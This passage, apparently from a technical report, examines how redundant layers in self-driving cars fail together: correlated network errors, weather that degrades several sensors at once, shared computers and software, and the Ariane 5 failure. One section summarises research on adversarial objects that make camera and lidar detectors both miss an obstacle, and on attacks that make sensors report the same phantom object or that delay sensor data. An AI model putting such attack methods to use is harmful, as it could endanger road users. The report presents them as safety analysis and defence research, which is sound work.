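Another developer, Waabi, tests its simulator's realism by comparing how its software drives in matching real and simulated situations, and reports a realism score of 99.7%. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, told Axios (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, 2026) that developers should have to prove a simulator's realism before regulators rely on simulated driving tests. That seems right, but these comparisons require real events, so they will cover the rarest situations least well.

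### Networks with separate data, designs and starting points

Gottschalk and colleagues used pairs of small image classifiers to test how much a developer can gain by keeping the training separate. One task was to identify handwritten letters from the EMNIST dataset, which has 26 classes. The other was to sort small colour photographs from the CIFAR10 dataset into ten classes of animals and machines.

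They varied three things. The two networks could learn from the same images or from two sets with no images in common. They could have the same architecture, or one could have an additional layer. Finally, they could use the same method or different methods for setting their initial random weights. Every network trained on half of the available images, so that pairs with shared data would not have an unfair advantage. Gottschalk and colleagues trained each of the eight combinations ten times and calculated the correlation between the two networks' failures. Four of the combinations show the pattern:

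| What the two networks shared | EMNIST: failure correlation | EMNIST: average accuracy | CIFAR10: failure correlation | CIFAR10: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, architecture and initialisation | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Data only | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Architecture and initialisation only | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| None of the three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

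Using separate data reduced the correlation noticeably, while changing the architecture or initialisation made almost no difference. Even networks that differed in all three were far from independent. They still learned from the same kind of image, and some letters are hard for any network to read.

Training the networks separately lowered their correlation but did not clearly make the pairs safer, because average accuracy fell as well. For EMNIST, the correlation formula from the last section gives a rough joint failure rate of about 6.5% whether the networks share everything or nothing. For CIFAR10, the rate rises from about 22% when they share everything to about 26% when they share nothing.

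Gottschalk and colleagues then checked whether hard images explained the remaining correlation. They sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. If difficulty fully explained the correlation, failures within each group should have been nearly independent, but statistical tests rejected independence. The correlation was lowest where the networks were most uncertain, at 0.27 for EMNIST pairs that shared nothing. In the four groups where the networks were most confident, it was at least 0.98.

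Networks seldom fail when they are confident, so those very high values probably come from few images. They still matter for a car that switches to a fallback when its detector is uncertain. In these experiments, the second network was most likely to repeat the first network's confident mistakes, which such a switch would miss.

### Training networks to disagree

A more direct approach is to penalise shared mistakes during training. Gottschalk and colleagues added a term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. When one network gave a wrong answer, the term penalised the other for assigning a high probability to the same answer. A weight, λ, set the strength of the penalty.

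For the letters, raising λ from 0 to 200 reduced the failure correlation from about 0.7 to below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from more than 91% to about 72%. A milder λ of about 7.5 worked better, bringing the correlation to around 0.5 and raising the accuracy of the two networks' combined answer by almost one percentage point from 93.5%. The penalty has a weakness in a task with 26 possible answers, because the second network can avoid the first one's wrong letter by outputting a different wrong letter.

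The results for five networks were similar. Without the penalty, each network was right on about 92% of images, and all five were wrong on about 4%. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on only a few images in a million. A moderate penalty reduced the share of images that all five got wrong to 3%. A strong penalty raised it to 7% and lowered the worst network's accuracy to 39%.

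Other loss functions reduced the correlation to zero or below, but they also made the individual networks worse, and the group improved less than it did with the moderate penalty. A network that fails at random on a quarter of its inputs is a poor backup even if its errors are uncorrelated with those of the other networks.

Different inputs helped more than different training. In the final experiment, five networks each viewed three-dimensional handwritten digits from a different angle and classified them. Without the penalty, the average failure correlation was only about 0.25, and adding the penalty brought no further improvement. The networks were much less accurate than those in the letter task, at roughly 70% to 81%, yet all five failed together on only about 3% of digits. Independent networks with the same accuracies would have failed together on about 0.1%.

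The experiments used toy tasks, with tiny images and networks of two or three main layers. Five views of a digit are also much more alike than a camera image and a lidar point cloud. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings don't apply directly to physically different sensors, and leave open whether training for independence would help in a real car. The experiments are good evidence against assuming independence, but they can't provide a value of ρ for a driving system.

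### Shared errors in driving detectors

More recent experiments use detectors designed for larger images and a wider range of objects. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several detectors on 2,000 images from a simulated drive through one town. They counted the objects on which every detector made an error, including misses and false detections.

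The detector YOLOv8n erred on about 19% of objects. It and a second detector with a different architecture shared errors on 9.6%, and a group of five different detectors shared errors on 4.4%. If five detectors each erred independently on 20% of objects, they would all err on about 0.03%.

The failure correlation depended heavily on which detectors were paired. Calculated from Nagao and Machida's figures, it is roughly 0.7 between YOLOv8n and its older relative YOLOv5n, about the same as for Gottschalk's networks with shared data. For FCOS and SSD, whose designs are less similar, it is roughly 0.2. Gottschalk and colleagues found that architecture barely mattered, but their architectures differed by only one layer, while FCOS and SSD differ throughout. The YOLO models may also share more of their training, so we can't attribute the whole difference to architecture.

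Nagao and Machida also gave the same YOLOv8n network images from up to five cameras, mounted as much as 60 centimetres to either side of the centre. Four extra cameras reduced shared errors to 9.7%, almost the same level as one different detector achieved with the original camera. Cameras this close together have nearly the same view, and the same network processes all their images.

These counts apply to a car that always picks the correct detector. With actual voting rules, much of the benefit disappeared. On a standard detection score from 0 to 1, the best single detector reached 0.588 and the best vote among the first four reached 0.609. Adding a fifth, weaker detector lowered that vote's score to 0.559.

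Detectors that use different sensors appear to fail together less often, at least at close range. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compared a camera-only detector with a lidar-only detector on 187,544 objects in recordings of real drives. The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%. Both missed the same 31.2%, compared with the 21.3% expected if their failures were independent, which corresponds to a failure correlation of about 0.40.

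The many distant and hidden objects in the data partly explain the high miss rates, and distance also explains some of the correlation. A distant pedestrian covers few pixels and returns few lidar echoes, so both detectors get little data. Within 10 metres, both detectors missed the same 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected if their misses were independent. The correlation was only about 0.16, well below the values for networks that use the same images. But a second layer can't reduce failures by much more than a factor of 1/ρ, so even a correlation of 0.16 limits the reduction to about sixfold.

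Replacing one camera detector with another would probably do less to prevent joint failures than adding lidar. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compared how strongly the success of three camera detectors and three lidar detectors depended on factors such as a pedestrian's distance and speed. The camera detectors depended on these factors to nearly the same degree, while the lidar detectors differed more from one another. Detectors that perform poorly under the same conditions are poor backups for one another, though the analysis did not count joint failures.

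### Do stronger models make more similar mistakes?

Driving systems are adopting large vision and language models. Studies of such models suggest that getting a second opinion from another company's model adds only a little independence.

Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on questions about images. The average correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Together, the 17 models carried about as much information as 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On one set of questions, the best model scored 86.3% and a weighted vote of all 17 scored 86.7%. Choosing the best answer from the group each time would have scored 95.1%. In examples from *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), three separately trained vision-language models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence without using the relevant part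 of the image.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 language models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

A model's maker is also a weak guide to which models will fail together. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of language models judge whether statements were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. With one method of reading them, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of cases in which both models accepted a false statement fell only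 from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, the correlation also fell, but joint errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. As in the EMNIST experiment, a lower correlation did not guarantee fewer joint failures, because the rate of joint failure also depends on each model's accuracy.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026) reports a similarly disappointing result with a checker from a different model family. The checker and the model it was meant to complement had the most similar errors of any two different models in the experiment. The benefit of a second stage seemed to depend on how much its errors differed from the first stage's, regardless of model family, though the experiment covered only six arrangements.

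Several studies have found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues examined 349 language models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but after accounting for this, Kim and colleagues still found that it rose with accuracy. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

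The trend is less certain for the newest models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The two smaller Claude models shared significantly more wrong answers with GPT-4.1 than chance would predict. The result for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, was not statistically significant, but it rested on only 12 questions that both models got wrong, too few to show that the trend has stopped. All of these studies used text questions, so their numbers may not hold for detecting pedestrians.

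Detectors can make more similar mistakes and still fail together less often if each one is more accurate. Suppose two weak detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians, with a failure correlation of 0.3. Both miss the same pedestrian 3.7% of the time, so the second detector catches 63% of the pedestrians the first one misses. Two stronger detectors might each miss 1%, with a correlation of 0.5. Both then miss the same pedestrian only about 0.5% of the time, which is much safer, but the second detector catches only about half of the pedestrians the first one misses. When Cao and colleagues substituted stronger camera or lidar detectors in tests on driving data, the share of objects that both sensors missed also fell.

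## Which conditions degrade cameras, lidar and radar at the same time?

Better training can't recover information that the sensors never recorded. If thick fog hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar, their detectors will miss the person even if trained on separate data. Whether the sensors fail together depends on what they share physically, including the air in front of the car, the dirt that other vehicles throw up and the body they are mounted on.

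### Light, laser pulses and radio waves

Fog reduces the contrast of a camera image. Its droplets scatter some of the light from a pedestrian out of its path and scatter other light into the lens, so the pedestrian fades into a grey background. An object at distance r keeps a fraction exp(−σr) of its original contrast, where the extinction coefficient, σ, describes how quickly the fog removes light with distance. Visibility, V, is the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, so V = 3.912/σ.

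The same droplets weaken lidar. Its pulse has to cross the fog twice, on the way out and on the way back, so the echo falls to exp(−2σr) of its strength in clear air. For a pedestrian 60 metres away, the two formulas give:

| Visibility | Contrast left in the camera image | Strength left in the lidar echo |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 63% | 39% |
| 200 m | 31% | 10% |
| 100 m | 10% | 1% |

Both losses depend on σ, so the camera and the lidar degrade together as the fog thickens. They don't necessarily fail at the same moment, because a sensitive lidar may still register an echo at 1% of its usual strength. Possenti and colleagues use the lidar formula to set the severity of simulated fog, but note that the formula doesn't model a lidar's detection range. Real fog also produces false echoes from just in front of the lidar. At night, light from the car's headlights crosses the fog twice, as the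 lidar's light does, so the camera's loss is greater than the table shows.

Smoke, dust, spray and falling snow also scatter both visible light and laser pulses. Smoke on the road was an issue in a recall by the robotaxi company Zoox.

Radar waves at 77 gigahertz are about 4 millimetres long, roughly a hundred times the width of a large fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. Raindrops are closer in size to the waves and weaken them more. Engineers estimate the loss from rain in decibels per kilometre as kR^α, where R is the rainfall rate and k and α depend on the radar's frequency and polarisation. Water, mud or ice on the radar's cover can weaken the signal further.

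### Which conditions separate the sensors?

Possenti and colleagues list rain, snow and ice, airborne dust and smoke, and dirt on the sensor covers as problems for all three sensors. Other conditions affect only one or two:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Receives little light | Little effect | No effect |
| Low sun | Glare hides objects | Noise can hide faint echoes | No effect |
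| Fog | Loses contrast | Loses range | Little effect |
| Smoke or airborne dust | Loses contrast | Loses echoes and gains false points | Some clutter |
| Rain, spray or snow | Drops and flakes blur or block the view | Loses echoes and gains false points | Signal weakens |
| Mud or ice on the covers | Blind patches | Blind patches | Signal weakens |
| Lidars and radars on other vehicles | Usually little effect | False points | False targets |
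| Reflective walls and barriers | Usually little effect | Usually little effect | Ghost objects |

Low sun degrades a camera but has little effect on a radar, which helps only if the car has a radar. Darkness degrades a camera but not a lidar, though some objects are still hard for both to detect. If a pedestrian at night wears a coat that absorbs the lidar's infrared light, the camera receives little light from the person and the lidar receives weak echoes. The darkness and the coat together make the pedestrian hard for both sensors to detect, although either alone might affect only one of them.

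Dirt can degrade several sensors at once when they are mounted close together. Spray from a lorry can coat a camera and the lidar next to it within seconds. Moving the sensors apart would help with a single splash of mud, but less with freezing rain, which can cover the whole car.

Fog can serve as the hard scene in Littlewood and Miller's difficulty model. Suppose a car meets 1% of its pedestrians in fog, where the camera misses 10% of them and the lidar misses 5%. In clear air, each sensor misses 0.1%. Assume the two sensors' misses are independent within each type of weather. Over all conditions, the camera misses about 0.2% of pedestrians and the lidar about 0.15%. Multiplying these overall rates gives a joint miss rate of about 3 in a million. The true rate is about 51 in a million, 17 times higher, and 98% of these joint misses happen in fog.

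Nearly all the joint misses in this example disappear if the manufacturer excludes fog from the operational design domain and the car reliably detects fog and stops driving. But the car has to detect the fog with the same sensors that the fog degrades, and it may already be in traffic when it does.

### Five categories of sensor fault

Weather is only one of the causes that Possenti and colleagues cover. Their taxonomy groups camera, lidar and radar problems by where they begin:

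| Category | Where the problem begins | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | In the sensor's own parts | A worn scanning mechanism narrows a lidar's field of view |
| Environmental | Outside the sensor | Snow fills the air and settles on the covers |
| Calibration | In the settings that describe a sensor's position, angle or optics | Vibration turns a camera away from its recorded angle |
| Software | In the sensor's built-in software, before any perception network | A radar sends an outdated list of targets |
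| Synergistic | In two or more of the other categories together | A lidar with a worn scanning mechanism drives into fog |

Possenti and colleagues use "fault" more broadly than ISO 26262 does. Their hardware, calibration and software faults mostly fall under that standard, but they also count fog and glare, which fall under ISO 21448. A manufacturer that does a separate analysis for each standard could easily overlook a synergistic fault, because each part of it may look acceptable on its own.

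Hardware faults are the easiest to handle with a backup because they usually affect one sensor. But salt and moisture can corrode the seals of all three sensors over the same winters, and a lidar's laser can permanently damage a camera's pixels.

Synergistic faults, in which two problems interact, are harder to detect than either problem alone. Fog removes lidar points in a fairly regular way, and a worn scanner leaves its own pattern of gaps. Together they can produce moving blind spots that look like ordinary changes in the scene, so a monitor designed to detect only the separate patterns may miss them.

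It isn't clear how often synergistic faults occur. Possenti and colleagues derived theirs by combining single faults, not by collecting them from accidents. In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues studied Autoware, an open-source driving system, and found that any one of the faults was enough to cause the failures they analysed. They say this agrees with the faults that users have reported to the Autoware Foundation, but those reports concern software and would probably not include a worn lidar in fog. Synergistic faults are plausible, but there is much better evidence that a single condition can degrade several sensors.

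### Healthy sensors that disagree

Calibration and timing errors can make sensor fusion fail even when every sensor works normally. To combine a camera image with lidar points, the software needs the exact position and orientation of each sensor and the exact time of each measurement.

Suppose months of vibration have turned the camera by one degree. Its images are still sharp, and the lidar still measures distance to within centimetres. But the camera now places a pedestrian 60 metres away about a metre (60 × tan 1°) from where the lidar places them.

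The effect of a misalignment between sensors depends on the type of fusion. In late fusion, each sensor's software detects objects on its own. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes how the system then pairs a camera detection with a lidar detection if their boxes overlap by more than a set amount. A pedestrian is about half a metre wide, so if one box shifts by a metre, the two no longer overlap. The system then has two unconfirmed detections instead of one confirmed pedestrian. If it reports only what both sensors agree on, it drops the person, even though both sensors detected them.

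Other networks combine the data before detecting anything. Many convert camera and lidar data into a shared bird's-eye view (BEV), a map of the surroundings seen from above. *GraphBEV++* (2026) explains that misalignment between the lidar and camera gives parts of the image the wrong depth. The network then attaches a pedestrian's appearance to the wrong place on the map.

A late measurement has a similar effect. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres between scans of a lidar that scans ten times a second. If the software treats the previous scan as the current one, it places a stationary pedestrian 1.4 metres too far away.

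*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) measured how such delays affect fusion networks. Delaying the lidar by one frame reduced the accuracy of 3D detection by up to 88.5%. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced accuracy by 73% in networks that track moving objects. The study delayed the data deliberately to simulate an attack, but an accidental delay of the same length would give the network the same data.

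Ordinary health checks can miss both kinds of error, because the data still arrive, the image is in focus and the point cloud has the usual number of points. Fusion software that gives less weight to a poor sensor doesn't help either, since neither sensor's data look poor. Possenti and colleagues recommend separate monitors that compare the sensors with one another, and checks on the time stamps and order of frames. They consider gradual drift especially dangerous, because the system keeps running while the sensors move out of alignment.

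Comparing the sensors can miss an error they share. If a minor collision tilts a roof mount that holds the cameras and the lidar, the sensors stay aligned with each other and give the same wrong position for every object. ISO's two temperature sensors that drift together have the same problem. To detect the tilt, the car needs an outside reference, such as the road surface or a mapped landmark. Heat can also make several sensors drift at once, since temperature changes affect the calibration of both lidar and radar.

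### Measured losses with one and two degraded sensors

Researchers measure how well fusion networks perform on bad sensor data by corrupting recordings of real drives. In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) used recordings from nuScenes, a public dataset from a car with six cameras and a 32-beam lidar. They added heavy simulated fog, snow or motion blur to the camera data, the lidar data or both. The networks had been trained only on clean recordings.

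Their main score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. BEVFusion, a well-known network that combines camera and lidar in a bird's-eye view, scored 68.5 on clean data. With corrupted data it scored:

| Simulated condition | Camera degraded | Lidar degraded | Both degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 65.9 | 63.3 | 58.9 |
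| Heavy snow | 63.0 | 64.8 | 56.4 |
| Heavy motion blur | 64.2 | 57.6 | 50.8 |

In all three conditions, degrading both sensors lowered performance by more than the sum of the separate losses. Fog lowered it by 2.6 points in the camera data alone and 5.2 in the lidar data alone, a total of 7.8, but by 9.6 when it was in both. For snow, the separate losses add up to 9.2 points and the joint loss was 12.1. The network can use one sensor to make up for some of the loss in the other, but it can do this less well when both are degraded. A test that degrades one sensor at a time will therefore underestimate the effect of real weather.

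How much performance drops when both sensors are degraded depends heavily on the network. In snow that affected both sensors, the scores of the seven networks ranged from 32.5 for FUTR3D to 58.4 for Ding and colleagues' design. Their network is designed to separate the information that camera and lidar share from what each adds, so that it can recover the shared part from whichever sensor still captures it. This works because fog blurs the camera image but weakens mainly the distant lidar echoes, so the lidar keeps its nearby points. In fog on both sensors, the new network lost 5.6 points, compared with 9.6 for BEVFusion. The improvement was much smaller in snow, where the new network lost 11.1 points and BEVFusion lost 12.1.

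The same experiments raise doubts about how redundant the sensors in a fused system are. BEVFusion's score fell from 68.5 to 11.3 when Ding and colleagues cut the lidar from 32 beams to one, and to 16.4 when they narrowed the lidar's view from a full circle to 90 degrees. In both tests, all six cameras still worked and covered every direction, but the network couldn't use them to make up for the lost lidar data. This supports Mobileye's argument that fusion makes sensors complementary, at least for this network.

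Training explains part of that dependence. With the lidar's view reduced to 180 degrees, BEVFusion scored 31.0 when trained only on clean data and 46.4 when its training included reduced views. Developers can therefore train a network to make better use of the remaining sensor, but only for the kinds of failure they include in training.

Newer networks handle some losses well. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a score of 74.9 on clean data and an average of 68.5 across the 20 types of corruption in nuScenes-C, another benchmark based on nuScenes. The network kept at least 99% of its accuracy when parts of the lidar data were missing. In snow, it scored 1.9 points lower than RoboFusion, an older network, which the paper attributes to snow degrading both sensors. The network is good at replacing data that one sensor has lost, but this helps less when the other sensor has lost data too.

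Two other designs have a similar limit. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module that lets a network handle missing or corrupted camera or lidar data. *SARFusion* (2026) chooses between the camera, the lidar and a fused result for each object, using an estimate of how reliable each sensor is in the current scene. This helps when a local failure hides an object from one sensor. But weather often affects the whole scene, so both sensors may provide poor data.

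Fog barely affects radar, but whether radar helps depends on how much the network has learned to use it. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five camera-radar networks with eight ways of disturbing the camera data and three ways of disturbing the radar data. Moderate camera disturbances caused severe losses in both object detection and depth estimation. The radar disturbances did less harm, largely because the networks relied mainly on the camera. A working radar therefore didn't protect them when the camera data were bad, so the camera can be a single point of failure in such a design even though the two sensors are physically different.

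These benchmarks add simulated fog and snow to clean recordings, but real storms also bring dirty sensor covers, slippery roads and drivers who behave differently. The networks are research models, and a robotaxi company may train its own on far more bad-weather data. The most important limit is that mAP is an average over many objects, so it doesn't show how often two separate detectors would miss the same pedestrian and can't be used to calculate a failure correlation ρ.

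### Objects that defeat several sensors at once

Security researchers have shown that someone can deliberately make a single object that fools a camera and a lidar together. Designers often assume this is unlikely because cameras respond to appearance and lidar responds to shape.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, gave the first demonstration. They designed objects that looked much like ordinary things on a road but that perception software failed to detect. The targets were the fusion systems in Autoware and in Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. Cao, Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the software in full. They tested the attack in three settings:

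| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Objects added digitally to 100 recorded driving scenes | Camera and lidar detectors both missed the object in more than 90% of cases |
| Physical objects in a miniature scene with real sensors | Both missed it at 85% to 90% of positions |
| Simulated drives with Apollo at 30 km/h | The car hit the object in all 100 runs |

With an ordinary object of the same kind, the simulated car stopped every time. In the runs that ended in a collision, the camera and lidar software both missed the object in every frame. A better fusion rule couldn't have helped, because there were no detections to combine. The researchers didn't test the attack on a full-size self-driving car for cost and safety reasons.

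Earlier researchers suggested adding radar as a possible defence, but doubted it would be complete. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* later found that a single type of object could affect camera, lidar and radar at the same time. Tests on a real vehicle testbed showed that such objects could continuously hide another vehicle from the car's perception system.

In the most recent work, *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for pedestrian-like objects that both a camera detector and a camera-lidar fusion detector would miss. They needed less knowledge of the target than earlier work did, using only the detectors' final outputs, and report high success rates from several viewing angles. They tested the objects digitally in nuScenes scenes, so it remains unclear how well the results would carry over to physical objects on a street.

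An attacker may not need to fool every sensor. *Fusion Is Not Enough* attacked camera-lidar networks through the camera alone. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an attack on lidar alone that compromised all eight perception algorithms it was tested on, including some that also used a camera. This fits the benchmark results, in which bad data from one sensor could spoil the fused output.

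Such attacks show that camera and lidar detectors can both miss the same object. An ordinary object with an odd shape or surface might have the same effect, but nobody can use these experiments to estimate how often a car would meet one by chance, because they were designed to find the worst case.

The defences are weaker than the attacks so far. Of the several that Cao, Wang and colleagues tried, the best was a filter that smooths the sensor data. It reduced the attack's success rate to 66% without making the software miss ordinary objects, but they expected an attacker who knew about the filter to be able to get around it. Retraining the camera detector with examples of the hostile objects reduced the rate to 69%. A more recent method, published by El-Fatyany in 2026 and listed in *Safety in Embodied AI*, moderates the inputs to a fusion detector while it runs.

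Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving perception and found that only a few dealt with fusion. They found no defences that account for consistency between sensors, which they consider an important gap. A consistency check should catch an attack on one sensor, because its output will no longer match the other's, but it can't catch an object that both sensors miss, because their outputs still match.

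False objects can pass the check too. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated an attack that makes the camera and lidar report the same nonexistent object in the same place. Khan inserted the false signals into the sensor data and didn't build the equipment to produce them on a road. If an attacker could produce them there, the agreement between the sensors would increase the system's confidence that the object was real, and the car might brake hard on an empty road.

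## Which software, computers and maps do the layers share?

A self-driving car may have two channels, such as one that drives by camera and one that drives by lidar, that can each find pedestrians, plan a path and brake without the other. Their networks may be trained separately, but both channels can still run on the same computers and use the same software and map. An error in any of these can affect both channels, even on a clear day with an ordinary pedestrian in the road.

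### What makers of driving computers duplicate

Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) compares the company's driving computer to two independent engines that normally work as one unit. If one develops a fault, the other takes over. Waymo also gives each critical driving system its own power source. Two inertial measurement systems, which track the car's motion, check each other.

Waymo doesn't specify whether both halves of the computer run the same software. If they do, a programming error could affect both. The computer uses the vehicle's liquid cooling system, so a leak could overheat both halves unless each has a separate cooling circuit.

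Waymo's driving system gets much of its computing power from two custom chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026). Waymo designed the chips to process and fuse raw camera, lidar and radar data, and to remove noise from dark images. A flaw in the noise removal could erase a faint pedestrian from the images on both chips.

NVIDIA sells driving computers to many carmakers, and its *In-Vehicle Computing* gives more detail about what its channels would share. The Hyperion platform it describes has two Thor chips on a single board, one operating system (DriveOS), 14 cameras, nine radars and one lidar. If one Thor chip fails, the other may still work. But damage to the board could disable both, and having a second chip wouldn't help if the only lidar failed.

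The layers can also share software. DriveOS includes CUDA, a set of libraries for calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), and TensorRT, which runs trained networks in real time. Another software layer, DriveWorks, connects programs to the sensors. NVIDIA's own driving software runs more than 20 networks and uses several different methods for each major function. This should help when one method is wrong, but a bug in TensorRT could affect every network that runs on it.

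TÜV SÜD has certified DriveOS 6.0 to ASIL D, the strictest of the four safety integrity levels in ISO 26262. This is evidence of careful development, which should make bugs rarer, but any bug that remains is present on both chips.

### How one error reaches both channels

The examples below are hypothetical, but each would affect the camera channel and the lidar channel together:

| Shared part | Example of an error that affects both channels |
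|---|---|
| Operating system | A 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after 49.7 days without a restart, and both computers freeze |
| Messaging software | A faulty device floods the car's network, and both channels receive their sensor data late |
| Compiler | The compiler wrongly removes a safety check from both programs, although separate teams wrote them |
| Numerical and GPU libraries | A library that converts networks to 8-bit numbers rounds the weak signals from distant pedestrians to zero |
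| Chip design | A certain sequence of instructions gives the wrong result on every chip of that type |
| Power supply | A short circuit lowers the voltage, and both computers restart |
| Clock | The clock jumps forward, and both channels underestimate the speed of an oncoming car |
| Calibration file | A workshop loads another car's file, and both channels put objects in the wrong place |
| Positioning | The estimated position is one lane off, and both channels obey the wrong traffic light |
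| High-definition map | The map shows a lane that the city has since closed, and both channels plan to use it |
| Remote connection | The connection drops when both channels need advice from a remote worker |

Some of these errors are easy to keep from affecting both computers at once, once an engineer has thought of them. The counter stops both computers together only if they started together, so restarting them on different days would leave one running. A compiler error is harder to find because the source code that each team reviews is correct.

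A shared clock can make the channels agree on a wrong answer. Both can estimate an oncoming car's speed by dividing the distance it has moved by the time between two measurements. At 14 metres a second, the car moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If the clock jumps forward by a tenth of a second between the measurements, both channels divide by 0.2 seconds and get 7 metres a second, so comparing them would not reveal the error. A radar would be a useful check because it measures speed from the change in frequency of its echo, which doesn't require the time between the two measurements.

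A map error can affect both the car's estimate of its position and the path it plans. Waymo compares live sensor data with a detailed map to work out the car's position, then uses the same map to plan its path. If roadworks have moved a kerb by a metre, software that matches the new kerb to the old one could place the car a metre to one side. The planner would then use both the wrong position and an outdated map. A second inertial unit can't correct this, because it measures only the car's motion. The best protection is for the car to observe the road directly as well. Waymo's cars respond to temporary signs, for example, and matching many landmarks at once reduces the effect of a single moved kerb.

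Losing a shared part is not always immediately dangerous. Waymo computes all driving decisions on the car, so the car can still brake for a pedestrian if it loses its remote connection. But without remote help, it may have to wait if it can't find its own way past an obstruction.

A second mobile network makes that loss less likely. For *DSM-MoC as Baseline*, Obiodu, Raman and colleagues (2022) drove a test car around south-east England and let it switch between two mobile operators. The car's median time to load a web page was 103 milliseconds, 12% faster than on the better network alone. A SIM card that left the choice of network to its provider took almost five times as long. The tests measured everyday variations in the networks, so they don't show how often both operators would fail together, for instance in a power cut.

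Nobody appears to have published how often failures in driving computers come from shared parts. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) therefore relies on an assumed figure to compare four designs. It sets the common-cause share of failures at 5% to 20% for complex components, which may share software, design or operating environment. This range came from preliminary estimates and guidelines agreed with an industry working group. The middle value, 12.5%, would limit the benefit of a second channel to roughly a factor of eight if every common cause hit both channels.

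Drago and colleagues also assumed that simple components, such as the two identical voters in one of the designs, fail only independently. This is reasonable because engineers can check a simple voter much more thoroughly than a neural network, but any mistake they miss will be in both voters.

### Ariane 5

The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, is the standard example of a backup failing for the same reason as the main unit. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, with identical hardware and software, to calculate its orientation and velocity. One was active, while the other ran alongside it, ready to take over.

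The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes how, about 37 seconds after ignition, each inertial reference unit tried to convert a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. The value exceeded 32,767, the maximum for such an integer. The program didn't protect this conversion against the error, and its specification required the processor to shut down after any such error.

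The backup unit shut down first. The active unit failed in the same way in the next 72-millisecond cycle, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, the rocket veered sharply, and air pressure tore the boosters from the main stage. This triggered the self-destruct system.

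The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it continued for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature because its launch procedure was different, but its developers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, which made the value too large.

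The developers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. But they hadn't checked that reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

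Testing didn't expose the mistake either. Simulations of the complete flight used software models in place of the real inertial units. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated accelerations from the planned flight would have revealed the mistake.

The Board traced the decision to shut down the processor on Ariane 5 to a culture of considering only random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit and switching to a working spare makes sense if the unit has a broken part, but this design shut down two units that had no hardware faults.

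### What carries over to cars

If a car's two computers run the same program, the same input can stop both, and an automatic restart won't help much if that input is still there.

Ariane 5 also shows the danger of reusing software that has worked well elsewhere. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* advertises the same computers, sensors and basic software for everything from Level 2 cars, which a human must supervise, to Level 4 cars, which drive themselves within their operational design domain. Long use in Level 2 cars is valuable evidence, but a robotaxi may run for longer, drive in different places and have no human to take over, so a limit that never mattered in a Level 2 car could become dangerous.

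A car has an important advantage over a rocket in flight because it can stop. From 50 km/h, hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes less than two seconds and about 12 metres. A simple backup can stop the car with a stored braking command, without running the software that failed. Stopping is not always safe, for example on a railway crossing or in fast traffic.

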